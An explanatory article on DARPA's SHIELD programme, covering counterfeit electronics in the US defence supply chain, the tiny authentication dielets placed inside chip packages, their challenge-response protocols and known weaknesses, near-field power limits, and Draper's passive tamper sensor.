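# DARPA's SHIELD programme: authentication dielets inside chip packages

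## Counterfeit chips and the tag DARPA asked for in 2014

Supply Chain Hardware Integrity for Electronics Defense (SHIELD) was a research programme of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the research arm of the US Department of Defense. It aimed to develop a radio tag small and cheap enough to go inside the housing of any ordinary chip, so that anyone who later handled the chip could check with a handheld reader whether it was genuine. DARPA issued its call for proposals in February 2014, awarded the first contracts around the start of 2015 and now lists the programme as complete. The tag is a complete integrated circuit, 100 micrometres (a tenth of a millimetre) on each side. It is called a "dielet", meaning a small die, the engineering term for a piece of silicon that carries a circuit. SRI International, one of the contractors, says the dielet is smaller than a grain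 of fine sand.

### From wafer to circuit board

An integrated circuit combines many transistors and other tiny components to perform a task, such as switching or amplifying a signal. Factories make many copies at once on a thin disc of silicon, called a wafer, and then cut the wafer into separate dies. A bare die is delicate and its contacts are very fine, so an assembly plant encloses it in a package that protects it and connects it to a circuit board. The word "chip" usually means the die and package together. A buyer sees only the package and the markings on top, which give the part number, the date of manufacture and sometimes a quality grade. In SHIELD, the dielet sits inside the package of another chip, the host chip, whose authenticity the buyer wants to check.

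After packaging, a chip passes through many organisations. *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2010), by the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, divided the American supply chain into five segments: original manufacturers, distributors and brokers, circuit board assemblers, defence contractors, and Department of Defense agencies. Military buyers often cannot follow the normal route through these segments because weapons stay in service for decades. When a system that is 10 or 20 years old needs a spare part, the original manufacturer may have stopped making it, so the buyer turns to the open market.

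*The Committee's Investigation into Counterfeit Electronic Parts in the Department of Defense* (2012), the record of a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing in November 2011, traces one such purchase. A company in Shenzhen, China, sold a batch of transistors to a British distributor, which sold them to a firm in California, which sold them to a broadcasting company in Massachusetts. The broadcasting company sent them as electronic scrap, among 72 pounds of surplus stock, to a business that both recycled and distributed parts. That business sold them as new to a subcontractor in Texas, which built them into filters for Raytheon. Raytheon delivered the filters in night-vision units for the Navy's SH-60B helicopter. Fairchild Semiconductor, the manufacturer named on the transistors, told the committee it believed they were not its devices. Raytheon learned of the problem from the committee's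 investigators.

### What counts as a counterfeit

The Department of Defense and its contractors define counterfeit electronics to include both imitations and genuine parts that someone has used, cleaned up and sold as new. Much of the raw material for counterfeits is discarded equipment. Senator Carl Levin, the committee's chairman, described at the hearing how workers in the Chinese city of Shantou took apart scrap electronics by hand, washed the components (sometimes in river water) and dried them on pavements. Counterfeiters might then sand off the old markings, recoat the top of the package to hide the scratches (a step known as black topping) and print a new part number or date, so that the part looked new to the naked eye.

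DARPA's announcement of the programme, *Tiny, Cheap, Foolproof* (2014), lists six kinds of counterfeit. The table adds where the silicon in each kind would normally have come from.

| Kind of counterfeit | Usual origin of the die | What the seller conceals |
|---|---|---|
| Recycled part sold as new | The original manufacturer | Earlier use and removal from a board |
| Unlicensed overproduction | A factory with the authorised design | That the factory exceeded its licence |
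| Test reject or sub-standard part | The original manufacturer | The poor test result |
| Falsely marked part | The original manufacturer | The true reliability grade or date |
| Clone or copy | Someone else | Its origin, and possibly low quality or hidden functions |
| Covertly repackaged part | The original manufacturer | That the die has a new package, for a use nobody authorised |

Only the clone necessarily contains the wrong silicon. With the other five, the circuit may be just what the label claims, and the deception is about who made the part, under what licence, how it performed in testing, or where it has been since. Ordinary electrical testing therefore catches few of them. A used chip will often work on the day of the test, but the manufacturer Xilinx told the committee that with such parts it may be "next to impossible to predict what amount of life is remaining".

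Closer inspection catches more counterfeits. A laboratory can wipe the package with strong solvents to see whether the markings come off, or open it and look at the die, which destroys the part. Buyers therefore test only samples, and a seller can exploit that. L-3 Communications, a defence contractor, bought more than ten thousand memory chips through a distributor after a laboratory approved 18 that the Chinese supplier had picked. L-3 noticed a problem when the failure rate of the chip in its cockpit displays rose from 8.5 to 27 percent. By then it had put parts from the suspect lot into more than 500 display units. Vivek Kamath, a Raytheon vice-president, complained to the committee that by the time his industry had worked out a new test, counterfeiters had found a way around it.

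### Why the Pentagon acted

The committee's report came out in May 2012, and its figures became the standard account of the problem. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2012) counted about 1,800 cases of suspect counterfeit parts, involving more than a million parts from over 650 suppliers. The cases dated from 2009 and 2010, according to AIN's *Senate Inquiry Finds Widespread Counterfeit Components* (2012). Staff traced just over 100 of the cases back through the supply chain and found that over 70 percent of the suspect parts led to China. The affected equipment included mission computers for the THAAD missile-defence system, where replacing the suspect memory devices cost nearly $2.7 million. It also included an ice-detection module on a Navy P-8A aircraft, in which the suspect part had fallen out of its socket and was rattling around.

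These numbers do not measure how common counterfeits were. The staff asked "a number of large defense contractors" and some of their testing companies to list cases in which they had suspected a counterfeit, so the count leaves out everyone the staff did not ask and everything the contractors missed. It may also include genuine parts, since the cases were only suspected. The committee concluded that the Department of Defense did not know the scale of the problem, citing as a reason that industry and government had filed only 271 reports in two years with the database meant for the purpose. Scientific American's *The Pentagon's Seek-and-Destroy Mission for Counterfeit Electronics* later cited a military estimate that up to 15 percent of spare and replacement parts were counterfeit, a figure that deserves caution given the committee's conclusion. The magazine also reported that accounts of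 catastrophic failures from counterfeit parts were hard to find.

But other evidence pointed the same way. In the Commerce Department survey, 39 percent of 387 companies and organisations had encountered counterfeits between 2005 and 2008, and the yearly count of incidents rose from 3,868 to 9,356, though some of the rise may reflect closer inspection. The Government Accountability Office, the investigative arm of Congress, tried to buy military-grade parts online and received 16, none of them legitimate, according to its report *DOD Supply Chain* (2012). Some vendors supplied parts under part numbers that did not exist.

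DARPA's announcement of SHIELD on 24 February 2014 cited the Senate committee's report and referred to more than one million suspect parts "over the past two years alone". The parts dated from 2009 and 2010, so the evidence was older than that wording suggests. Still, there is little sign that the problem had gone away by 2014, or that it has since. ERAI, which collects reports of suspect parts from laboratories, distributors and manufacturers, classed about 69 percent of the parts reported to it in 2025 as suspect counterfeits, according to its *2025 Annual Report*.

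### The specification

DARPA's answer was to stop inferring a part's history from its appearance and to give the part something that could vouch for it. The Pentagon had already tried marking components with inks that contain plant DNA. SHIELD was to be more sophisticated and to give an immediate answer. In the 2014 announcement and on its programme page, DARPA set these requirements:

- The dielet measures 100 by 100 micrometres.
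- It costs less than one US cent per unit.
- It contains a full encryption engine.
- It carries passive sensors, which work without power and register attempts to image, unsolder or open the chip.
- It has no electrical connection to the host chip.
- Its insertion changes neither the design nor the reliability of the host chip.

About a year and a half later, DARPA's *Teeny Tiny Guardians of Our Chips* (2015) gave two more design targets: up to 100,000 transistors per dielet, and power consumption below 50 microwatts (millionths of a watt).

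Each requirement is modest alone, but meeting them all together is difficult. The small size helps keep the price down, because a wafer costs much the same to process however many dies it holds. A standard 300-millimetre wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres, and a dielet takes up a hundredth of a square millimetre. One wafer would therefore yield about seven million dielets, ignoring the gaps for cutting and any faulty dies. At a cent each, they would bring in about 70,000 dollars, which has to cover testing and the loading of secret keys as well as the silicon.

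The encryption engine pushes the cost up. Fitting 100,000 transistors into 10,000 square micrometres leaves a tenth of a square micrometre for each, before allowing room for anything else. Only a fairly advanced manufacturing process packs transistors that tightly, and advanced wafers cost more. A larger dielet on an older process would give each transistor more room, but each wafer would yield fewer dielets.

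The dielet has no electrical connection to its host chip, so the chipmaker need not redesign anything or fear that a faulty tag will short out an expensive product. A trusted party can also attach dielets to existing chips. But the dielet cannot draw current from its host and has no room for a battery, so all its energy must come by radio from the reader. An antenna a tenth of a millimetre across collects very little energy, so the reader has to come within about half a millimetre, according to Scientific American, and the whole dielet, including its encryption engine, has to stay under the 50-microwatt limit.

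The dielet has no power between readings, which is when tampering would happen, so a conventional sensor that a processor checks from time to time would not work. Light or heat has to cause a lasting change in the sensor, and the dielet has to report that change the next time a reader powers it.

Because it has no connection to the host chip, a dielet cannot examine the circuit beside it. It can prove its own identity, which is evidence about the host chip only while the two stay together. So DARPA also wanted a tag that nobody could move from one package to another. Kerry Bernstein, the programme manager, asked for a dielet "robust in operation, yet fragile in the face of tampering". Nextgov's *DARPA Chip Aims to Secure Electronics Throughout the Supply Chain* (2014) more dramatically described tags that would self-destruct if outsiders tried to copy them. The dielet's small size helps make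 it fragile, since a sliver of silicon about 10 micrometres thick breaks easily, but this also makes it hard to handle in the factory. By 2015 researchers were making dummy dielets just to learn how to cut, sort and place them.

DARPA's call for proposals set a goal of "100 percent assurance" against all six kinds of counterfeit. Protection against some of them, such as overproduced chips and test rejects, also depends on who controls the supply of dielets and who keeps the records. A packaging plant that makes more chips than its licence allows can put a valid dielet in each extra chip if it has a stock of them. A chip that fails its final test after packaging already has a working dielet inside, so a later buyer will learn of the failure only if somebody has entered it in the central record.

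### A check that anyone could make

Bernstein wanted "an untrained operator at any place along the supply chain" to be able to test a component on the spot, at almost no cost. The operator would plug a pen-like probe into an inexpensive device such as a smartphone and hold the probe against the package. The device would send the dielet's serial number to a central server owned by industry rather than the government. The server would send back a challenge, and the dielet would return its sensor readings and an encrypted answer that only the right dielet could produce. If the probe got no reply, or the data did not match the record, the operator would put the part aside for inspection. Large shipments could go past an automated probe.

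This check takes much less skill than the solvent test, because the person doing it does not have to know what a sanded package looks like. It also leaves the part usable, so a buyer could check every chip in a delivery rather than 18 chosen by the seller. But the buyer has to rely on the server and a connection to it, and chipmakers have to take part. Bernstein called SHIELD a technology demonstration, which DARPA would fund and industry would then adapt for its own use.

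### Phases and first contracts

DARPA planned three phases, in which contractors would first develop the separate technologies, then design and manufacture the dielet, and finally demonstrate the scheme in a working supply chain. RFID Journal's *DOD Sees Tiny RFID Chip as a Way to Verify Electronics* gave the timetable for Northrop Grumman, one of the contractors. The company had 18 months, until mid-July 2016, to build and test chips and a reader for the dielet's key functions. By January 2018 it was to finish a fully functional dielet, demonstrate end-to-end authentication and deliver 1,000 dielets for insertion into components. The last phase, with dielets inside real products and manufacturers connected to the network, would end in January 2019.

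Defense One's *DARPA doubles down on anti-counterfeiting program* reported that three organisations won the first contracts. Charles Stark Draper Laboratory, of Cambridge, Massachusetts, received 4.1 million dollars. The defence manufacturer Northrop Grumman received 12.3 million, and SRI International, a research institute in Menlo Park, California, received 6.8 million. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *SRI International joins Northrop and Draper to safeguard military from counterfeit electronics* (2015) places the Northrop work with the company's Electronic Systems segment in Linthicum, Maryland. SRI's contract was due for completion by July 2016, according to Washington Technology's *SRI to help identify counterfeit electronics under $6.8M contract* (2015). Northrop's first phase was due to end at the same time, so SRI's award probably paid for the first phase alone. The three contracts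 total 23.2 million dollars, a little under half of the four-year programme's budget, which Scientific American gave as 50 million.

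## How a dielet proves its identity by radio

A serial number printed on a chip's package can state what the chip is (identification) but cannot prove it (authentication), because anyone who can read the number can print it on another package.

A unique number on each chip doesn't prove that the chip is genuine, even if buyers can check it against the manufacturer's list. A counterfeiter can buy one genuine chip and print its number on a thousand fakes, which will all match the list. The manufacturer may eventually notice a thousand enquiries about one number, but by then many buyers will have accepted a fake, and the number doesn't show which chip is real. Long random numbers stop a counterfeiter from guessing valid ones, but not from copying them. Putting the number in an ordinary radio tag helps little, since anyone with a reader can record what the tag transmits and program it into a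 blank one.

A secret password has the same weakness if the tag sends it to every reader that requests it. The tag therefore has to show that it holds a secret without sending it. The usual method is challenge-response, in which the verifier sends a fresh number and the tag returns an answer that only its secret key could produce. Preneel's lecture slides, *Entity authentication and key establishment*, compare the common methods and list passwords as vulnerable to both guessing and eavesdropping, while a smart card that answers challenges with a secret key resists both.

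### One check, step by step

The SHIELD dielet computes its answers with the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a widely used cipher. AES turns a block of 128 bits into another block of 128 bits under the control of a secret key. The same key and input always give the same output, but to anyone without the key the output looks random. The dielet has a copy of its key and so does the server. A check then runs as follows:

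1. The radio field of the reader's probe powers the dielet, which transmits its identity number. A smartphone passes the number on to the server.
2. The server looks up the key that belongs to that number, picks a random challenge and sends the challenge back unencrypted.
3. The dielet encrypts the challenge with its own copy of the key and returns the result, along with the state of its tamper sensors.
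4. The server encrypts the same challenge with its copy of the key and compares the two results. If they match, the dielet has passed.

The server sends a challenge C, and the dielet returns R = E(K, C), where E is AES encryption and K is the dielet's key. The server accepts R if it equals the E(K, C) that the server computes itself. A successful check can also bring up the part's record. Northrop Grumman's system retrieves component data from a central database, according to *Len Chorosinski, Consulting Engineer, Northrop Grumman*, the abstract of a talk at CALCE, an electronics centre at the University of Maryland. The operator could compare that data with the markings on the package.

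The challenge can travel unencrypted because knowing it does not help an eavesdropper. He sees C and R, but the next check will use a different C, and nobody has published a practical way to work out an AES key from such pairs. He could also send his own challenges to a genuine dielet and store the answers in a fake. At one answer per second, he would have about 32 million after a year. But a 128-bit challenge can take about 3.4 × 10^38 values, so the chance that he has stored the answer to the server's next challenge is about one in 10^31. The server's challenges must be unpredictable, though, because otherwise he could collect the right answers in advance.

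The operator also has to trust the phone. *DTR-SHIELD* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2024), an academic proposal for an improved protocol, assumes a trustworthy phone and a secure channel to the server. A rigged phone could display a pass for any part. It could also forward the challenge to a genuine dielet elsewhere, since a correct answer shows that a dielet with the right key replied but doesn't show where that dielet was.

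The harm a rigged phone can do depends on where the dielet's answer is checked. DARPA described a server that receives the answer. Serge Leef of DARPA gave a slightly different account in *Ensuring the Physical Security of Microelectronics*, an article from the defence electronics association AFCEA, in which the server computes a challenge-response pair and sends it to the reader. If that pair includes the expected answer, a rigged phone could copy it and report a false success to the server as well as to the phone's owner. If the expected answer stays on the server, the phone can still show its owner a false result, but it cannot fake an entry in the central record without a genuine dielet to answer the challenge.

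### Repeated answers and counters

DARPA's call for proposals included an example protocol in which the dielet encrypts the challenge and its sensor readings separately, always in the same way. *Secure and Efficient Initialization and Authentication Protocols for SHIELD*, by Jin and van Dijk of the University of Connecticut, shows why this is a flaw. If someone sends the same challenge twice, the answers differ only if the sensor readings have changed. An attacker can therefore find out whether the sensors have registered tampering before the server checks the part.

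They proposed adding a counter that goes up with every check. The dielet encrypts the challenge and the counter together and uses the result as a mask for the sensor readings S:

R = E(K, C | counter) XOR S

The bar means that the dielet joins the two numbers end to end, and XOR combines two strings bit by bit in a way that a second XOR undoes. The server knows the key, the challenge and the counter, so it can compute the same mask and remove it. The counter never repeats, so the same challenge now gives a different answer each time. The scheme also needs one encryption instead of two, and Jin and van Dijk put the traffic between dielet and phone at 258 bits, down from 448. Lee and colleagues list 158 bits for the same protocol, but the formula in their text gives at least 228, so 258 is probably right.

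But the dielet and the server have to agree on the count. Lee and colleagues point out that a malicious phone can advance the dielet's counter without changing the server's count, and a genuine part may then fail its check. They propose adding a second counter to the dielet, which brings the number of encryptions back up to two or three. A counter also needs memory that the dielet can update, which is awkward for a tag whose key is stored in write-once memory.

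The counter can also limit how often anyone can query a dielet. A circuit's power use and radio emissions vary slightly with the data it is processing, and an attacker who records them over enough encryptions can sometimes work out the key (a side-channel attack). An 8-bit counter, the size that Lee and colleagues assume, has only 256 values, so a dielet that stops responding when they run out gives an attacker few encryptions to record, but it also limits how often honest buyers can check the chip. In *A Strong Mutual Authentication Protocol for SHIELD*, Ozcanhan and Turksonmez (2020) argued that the improved protocols were still open to side-channel attacks. In their own version, the server must also prove its identity to the dielet, which by their account takes more messages, memory, encryption and energy. These demands are a serious drawback for a dielet that has only 50 microwatts to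 run on.

These criticisms apply to published protocols. SRI and Northrop Grumman mention a cryptographic challenge and response in summaries of their work but do not give the message format, so it is unclear whether either finished dielet had the flaw in DARPA's example.

### SRI's dielet

SRI International's team made its dielet on a 28-nanometre process at TSMC, the Taiwanese contract chipmaker. Bernstein, Kane and Lantman give its thickness as 30 micrometres in *SHIELD Supply Chain Assurance Technology*. An ordinary radio tag is a chip attached to a much larger antenna. SRI put two antennas on the dielet itself, presumably one for power and one for data, so nothing else has to go into the host chip's package.

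Each dielet has a 64-bit identity number and a 256-bit secret key. In *A microscopic RF Authentication IC for Preventing Counterfeit Electronics*, Kane, Braun and colleagues say that SRI writes both into permanent memory at wafer probe, the electrical test done before the dies are sawn apart, and enrols them with the server. They say the key makes the dielet unclonable. Every dielet has the same circuit, so this holds only as long as the key stays secret.

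The key is therefore exposed while it is being written, because the test station has to handle it. *Security Enclave Architecture for Heterogeneous Security Primitives for Supply-Chain Attacks* (2025), a paper about larger chips, describes a similar threat in which a dishonest test facility copies a chip's identity during registration and uses it to register a counterfeit. Jin and van Dijk worried more about the journey from the dielet factory to the plant that inserts the dielets. In their scheme, each dielet uses its own random number generator to make its key and serial number, and it becomes usable only after a two-stage activation. They estimated that their additions to DARPA's protocol, including the counter, would take up 4 percent of the dielet's permitted area on a 32-nanometre process.

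SRI's reader is a small radio unit controlled by an Android phone or tablet. The device connects to the server through a virtual private network, an encrypted channel across the internet. SRI ran the server on Amazon's commercial cloud and stored the dielet keys with Amazon's key management service. Kane and colleagues report that a complete check took one to two seconds, including internet delays, which is fast enough for a person checking parts by hand. The figure comes from the developers, who do not say how many dielets they tested or how often a genuine one failed to respond.

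### Northrop Grumman's dielet

Northrop Grumman used a denser process, GlobalFoundries' 14-nanometre technology, which fits more circuits into the same area. *Supply Chain Hardware Integrity for Electronics Defense (SHIELD) Using Small "Dielets"*, an abstract by the company's team, gives the dielet's thickness as 20 micrometres. A single coil in the reader, working at 5.8 gigahertz, powers the dielet and exchanges data with it. RFID Journal reported that the Seattle company NoiseFigure Research was developing the reader and that RFID Global Solution was developing the software.

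The memory came from a specialist supplier, Kilopass (2017), whose press release shows how little space and power the design allowed. It holds 320 bits, which store the dielet's identity and encryption key. That is just enough for a 64-bit number and a 256-bit key, the sizes SRI used, although Kilopass gives only the total. Reading the memory takes 10 microwatts, a fifth of DARPA's limit for the whole dielet. The memory occupies just under 0.003 square millimetres of the dielet's 0.01. If that figure is roughly right, storing 40 bytes takes up more than a fifth of the silicon. The memory is one-time programmable, so writing a bit changes the silicon permanently. The contents survive without power, and nobody can erase an identity and write a new one over it.

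The dielet also includes a physically unclonable function (PUF), a circuit that derives a value from random variation in manufacturing. In one common type of PUF, each memory cell contains two nominally identical halves, and tiny differences between them determine whether the cell settles at 0 or 1 when the power comes on. A few hundred cells give a pattern that is different on every chip and that even the manufacturer cannot choose or reproduce. Some cells are so evenly balanced that they settle differently from one day to the next, so a chip that uses the pattern as a key needs extra circuitry to correct the errors.

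An advantage of a PUF, according to Yu, Wang and colleagues (2019), is that it stores no critical secret in memory for an attacker to steal. The value exists only while the chip has power. Leef told AFCEA that each dielet is queried at manufacture for its PUF identity, which he compared to a birth certificate. He was speaking of SHIELD in general, but his account fits Northrop Grumman's design better than SRI's, since SRI describes a key written into memory.

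Even there, the dielet cannot rely on the PUF alone, since Kilopass says that its memory holds the encryption key. Designers often combine the two by storing the key in scrambled form and using the PUF value to unscramble it, so that someone who reads the memory under a microscope gets nothing useful. Northrop Grumman may have done this. *System and method for providing security services* (2023), a US patent that builds on the company's dielet, mentions a PUF among its key-protection techniques but does not explain how it works with the stored key. The patent does make clear that the server must have the same key as the dielet, so the server's copy needs separate protection even if a PUF makes the key harder to extract from the silicon.

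The same patent also describes a reader fixed inside a computer, in place of the handheld one. An expansion card connects by cable to a small antenna above the dielet, and the server can then repeat the check at intervals while the machine is in use. No operator with a probe would be needed, but every machine would need its own reader.

### Power and range

An alternating current in the coil of the reader's probe creates a changing magnetic field, which drives a current in the dielet's antenna, a loop of metal. The dielet converts this current into direct current and runs on it. Wireless phone chargers and contactless bank cards use the same principle, called near-field coupling. It works at distances well below the wavelength of the signal, where most of the field's energy stays close to the coil instead of travelling away as radio waves. At 5.8 GHz the wavelength is about 5 centimetres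 and the near field extends for roughly 8 millimetres.

The dielet has to be much closer than that, partly because the field weakens so fast. On the axis of a circular coil of radius a, the field at distance z is proportional to

a² / (a² + z²)^(3/2)

Once the distance z is several times the coil radius a, the field falls with the cube of the distance. *Electromagnetic Field Exposure Assessment and Mitigation Strategies for Wireless Power Transfer Systems* (2025) describes the same pattern for inductive chargers. The power the dielet can collect is proportional to the square of the field, so doubling the distance cuts the power by a factor of about 64. For a given current, a larger reader coil strengthens the field at distance z only until its radius reaches about 1.4 times z. Beyond that, it spreads the field over an area the dielet cannot use.

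The dielet's small size also limits the voltage in its antenna, which is proportional to the area of the loop and to the frequency. The loop in a contactless bank card can enclose around 4,000 square millimetres, while a loop on a dielet encloses at most 0.01, so it produces 400,000 times less voltage per turn in the same field. Working at 5.8 GHz instead of a bank card's 13.56 MHz raises the voltage by a factor of about 430. The dielet still has only roughly a thousandth of the card's voltage per turn, which is why both the antenna and the reader had to be so different from those of ordinary tags.

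*The Optimal Location and Size of an Intermediate Coil* (2020) puts the useful range of such links for high-power transfer at about two coil diameters. *RF Wireless Power Transfer to Chip-Scale Apparatuses*, an invention description from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's Office of Technology Management, gives five diameters as the distance beyond which transfer is negligible. By these rules of thumb, a coil 100 micrometres across has a useful range of about 0.2 millimetres for high-power transfer, and almost no transfer occurs beyond 0.5 millimetres.

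In *RF and Acoustic methods for Power & Communication*, Gong, Gao and colleagues in the Illinois group, working for SHIELD, measured a link at the upper end of that range. They used three coils of very different sizes, tuned to pass energy from one to the next. At 2 GHz and a separation of 500 micrometres, about 0.2 percent of the power arrived (−27 decibels), so the reader would have to send about 25 milliwatts to deliver 50 microwatts. Moving the coils 600 micrometres out of line reduced the transfer by another 6 decibels, raising the requirement to 100 milliwatts. A battery-powered reader could easily supply either amount, although the real figures would be higher because the dielet also loses energy when it converts the current.

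The cube law would raise the 25 milliwatts to 1.6 watts at one millimetre and to 25 kilowatts at five millimetres. Different coils would do better than this scaling, and the Illinois group proposed a set for longer distances. But half a millimetre is close to the practical limit for a bare dielet and a handheld probe, and it matches the reading distance Scientific American reported for SHIELD. The measurement used test coils on a silicon wafer. Neither SRI's poster nor Northrop Grumman's abstract gives a measured range for a finished dielet.

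The half-millimetre includes any packaging above the dielet, so the dielet has to sit near the surface. The operator also needs to know where to put the probe, and RFID Journal reported that the dielet would go at a marked position. Metal packages are a harder problem because, as Gong and colleagues note, electromagnetic waves are unsuitable for them. This is one reason the project also experimented with ultrasound. On a finished circuit board, a heat sink on top of the chip would also prevent a reading by keeping the probe too far away.

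### How long the radio exchange takes

The link carries data as well as power. A reader can send bits by varying the strength of its field, and a tag can reply by changing how much energy its antenna absorbs, which the reader detects as a slight change in its coil. The field also powers the dielet, so each dip in strength leaves the dielet with less energy. *Near-Field Wireless Power Transfer to and Communication with Chip-Scale Devices* (Arakawa, 2017), a master's thesis from the Illinois group, treats sending power and data together as a distinct design problem.

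In Northrop Grumman's design, the dielet receives data at 6.25 kilobits per second and sends it at 125 kilobits per second. The slow receiving rate probably keeps the dielet's receiver simple and its power use low. The table applies these rates to the 448 bits of DARPA's example protocol, which are assumed to be a 64-bit identity number and three 128-bit blocks.

| Message | Direction | Bits | Time |
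|---|---|---|---|
| Identity number | Dielet to reader | 64 | 0.5 ms |
| Challenge | Reader to dielet | 128 | 20.5 ms |
| Encrypted challenge | Dielet to reader | 128 | 1.0 ms |
| Encrypted sensor readings | Dielet to reader | 128 | 1.0 ms |
| Total | | 448 | 23.0 ms |

The challenge takes up almost 90 percent of the time. A real exchange would be somewhat longer, because the dielet must start up and encrypt, and because radio messages carry extra bits for timing and error checking. Still, 23 milliseconds is 1 to 2 percent of the one to two seconds that SRI reported for a whole check. SRI's dielet may use other data rates, but the comparison suggests that most of the wait comes from the phone, the network and the server. A company that wanted to check parts faster on an assembly line would gain more from speeding up these three than from speeding up the radio link.

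### What follows from a shared key

In an AES check, the dielet and the server hold the same key, which the server needs to compute the expected answer. Anyone who can verify a dielet this way can also impersonate it. In his comparison, Preneel lists this as the remaining weakness of smart cards with a secret key. SHIELD therefore cannot put the keys in its readers, because a single stolen reader would let a counterfeiter imitate every dielet it could check. Only the server can verify a dielet, so the operator has to trust the server's result.

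The reader therefore needs a connection to the server. Without it, the reader can obtain the dielet's identity number but cannot test the dielet, which is no better than reading a printed serial number. Military depots, ships and secure buildings often restrict internet access or have none. In principle, the server could give a depot a batch of single-use challenges and correct answers in advance for the parts the depot expects, but the depot would then have to guard the answers. The server also has to last, because a weapon may need spare parts 20 years after their manufacture. If the company that supplied the dielets had closed its server by then, the buyer could not test them.

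A break-in at the server would be worse than any attack on a single dielet, because a thief with the server's list of keys could copy every identity on it. Someone who cuts open a dielet and extracts its key can copy only that one, and the server may detect the copies when the same number turns up in several places. The thief would not have to manufacture dielets, because the reader receives only radio signals. A larger and cruder tag would work if it fitted inside the package and gave the right answers. The owners of genuine chips could not change the stolen keys, which sit in permanent memory inside sealed packages. SRI's use of a key management service addresses this risk, since such services are built to keep keys from leaving protected hardware. But an insider with permission to request answers could still abuse the server without seeing a key. Separate servers for separate manufacturers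 would limit the damage from one break-in.

Public-key cryptography avoids much of this. The dielet would sign the challenge with a private key, and anyone could check the signature with the matching public key. Public keys can't be used to make signatures, so a thief who copied the server's list of them would gain nothing. *Modern Symmetric Cryptography methodologies and its applications* (2009) notes in its discussion of radio tags that challenge-response standards cover both approaches. RFID Journal reported that one wafer would yield 3.5 million dielets. At 32 bytes each, their public keys would take up about 112 megabytes, so a phone could store them and check parts offline.

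The radio link would be fast enough, since a typical signature of 512 bits would take about 4 milliseconds to send at Northrop Grumman's rate. But making a signature takes far more steps than encrypting a block with AES, and each step uses energy, so a dielet running on 50 microwatts would have to work slowly. The signing circuit would also take up space needed for the memory, radio and sensors. These limits made AES the natural choice for a one-cent tag in 2014. Even with a public-key dielet, a phone would have to contact a server to find out whether a manufacturer had reported a part stolen or rejected since the phone's last update.

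## What the dielet records about tampering and proves about its host chip

A correct answer to the server's challenge shows only that a dielet with the right key has replied. The dielet cannot examine the chip in the same package, so a fake chip packaged with a genuine dielet would also pass the check.

To conclude that the chip is genuine, a buyer also needs to know that someone originally put the dielet with a genuine chip and that the two have stayed together since. Binding is the physical and recorded link between the dielet and the chip. SHIELD relied on three things for it: sensors that record tampering, a dielet that breaks when someone tries to move it, and a server entry that ties the dielet to a particular chip. The sensors and breakage only help once the dielet is in place, so the buyer depends on the server's record, and the people who wrote it, to know that the dielet was inserted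 with a genuine chip.

### A sensor that works without power

Draper, one of the three original contractors, developed a sensor for heat and X-rays. It stores electric charge on a floating gate, a conductor surrounded by insulation. Flash memory stores data in the same way and is designed to hold its charge for years. Draper wanted the sensor to keep its charge during normal storage and use but lose it at the temperatures that melt solder.

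*Thermal event sensor* (Bousquet, Chaparala and colleagues, 2019), a patent on work that Draper did under its DARPA contract, describes a sensor whose floating gate is connected to several layers of metal with oxide, an insulator, between them. The charge spreads across the metal, and the large area of contact between metal and oxide gives it many places to leak. The number of connected layers affects how much charge the sensor holds and how fast the charge leaks, so a designer can adjust the sensor for a particular use. The design suits ordinary chip manufacturing, which already lays down metal and oxide for wiring.

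Heat speeds up the leak in two ways. Some electrons gain enough energy to escape from the metal into the oxide. Others combine with positively charged impurities (ions) that drift through the oxide towards the metal. In both cases the charge Q falls exponentially from its starting value Q₀:

Q(t) = Q₀ e^(−t/τ)

The time constant τ is the time the charge takes to drop to about 37 percent of its starting value. It differs between the two mechanisms and shrinks as temperature rises. At ordinary temperatures τ is so long that the loss is negligible, but a minute or two in a soldering oven causes a measurable drop.

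Before the dielet leaves a trusted site, technicians charge the gate by applying about ten volts, which pushes electrons through a thin layer of oxide. They take a first reading and then disable the charging circuit. The sensor can then lose charge but not regain it, so a counterfeiter can't erase a record of heating by recharging the gate.

The sensor needs power only when someone reads it. A circuit varies a voltage until a chosen current flows through a transistor next to the floating gate, and the voltage needed indicates how much charge is left. Reading the sensor does not use up the charge. The patent's example current is 100 microamps. Even at one volt, that would take 100 microwatts, twice DARPA's limit for the whole dielet, so a version for SHIELD would have needed a smaller current or a very brief reading.

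### What Draper measured

*Physical anti-tamper protection and passive sensor technologies*, a DARPA conference poster by Draper's two lead researchers, Freifeld and Chaparala, reports tests of the sensor. They put it through a reflow oven, which heats a circuit board until the solder melts, and measured the remaining voltage after different numbers of passes. Each pass, which they call a thermal event, kept the sensor above 200 °C for about 90 seconds. They describe the link between exposure and charge loss as predictable, which would make it possible to estimate how many times the part has been soldered.

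Freifeld and Chaparala also exposed the sensor to X-rays from a small 50-kilovolt source 3 centimetres away. A dose of about 700 rad (a unit of absorbed radiation) shifted the voltage about as much as one thermal event. Micro-CT, which builds a three-dimensional image of a chip's interior from many X-ray pictures, typically delivers around 20,000 rad, almost 30 times as much. They add that degrading a chip appreciably would take more than 10,000 rad, and conclude that the sensor would "certainly" detect anyone who used X-rays to copy the host chip's design or make it fail early.

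However, 20,000 rad is the dose at an unshielded part, and a careful attacker could reduce what the dielet receives. In tests reported in the same poster, a lid made of Kovar, a metal alloy common in sealed packages, blocked the X-rays completely at a thickness of 10 mils (a quarter of a millimetre). A dielet under such a lid would not register the test dose, but a reader couldn't reach it by radio either. A dielet outside the lid would register the X-rays unless the person taking the images first covered it with a small piece of metal. More powerful scanners produce X-rays that penetrate metal better, so a thin cover would not always work.

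The reading also doesn't distinguish heat from X-rays, since both lower the same voltage. One pass through a soldering oven looks much like a dose of 700 rad. This hardly matters to a buyer who only needs to decide whether to set the part aside, but it matters more to an investigator trying to find out whether someone reused the part or tried to copy its design.

All of these results come from Draper. The soldering graph shows an average voltage, so it does not show how much individual sensors differ. If two sensors with the same history can differ by as much as one soldering shifts the voltage, the server can learn little from a single reading unless it has an earlier one from the same dielet.

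Years of normal use are a harder test for the sensor than an oven. For flash memory, engineers often assume that the charge-loss time τ is proportional to e^(E/kT), where T is the absolute temperature, k is Boltzmann's constant and E is an activation energy of about 1.1 electronvolts. Charge then leaks roughly 7,000 times faster at 230 °C than at 100 °C, a temperature that a busy processor can approach. If Draper's sensor behaved like this, it would lose as much charge in ninety seconds of soldering as in a week at 100 °C, and a few weeks of heavy use would look like several solderings.

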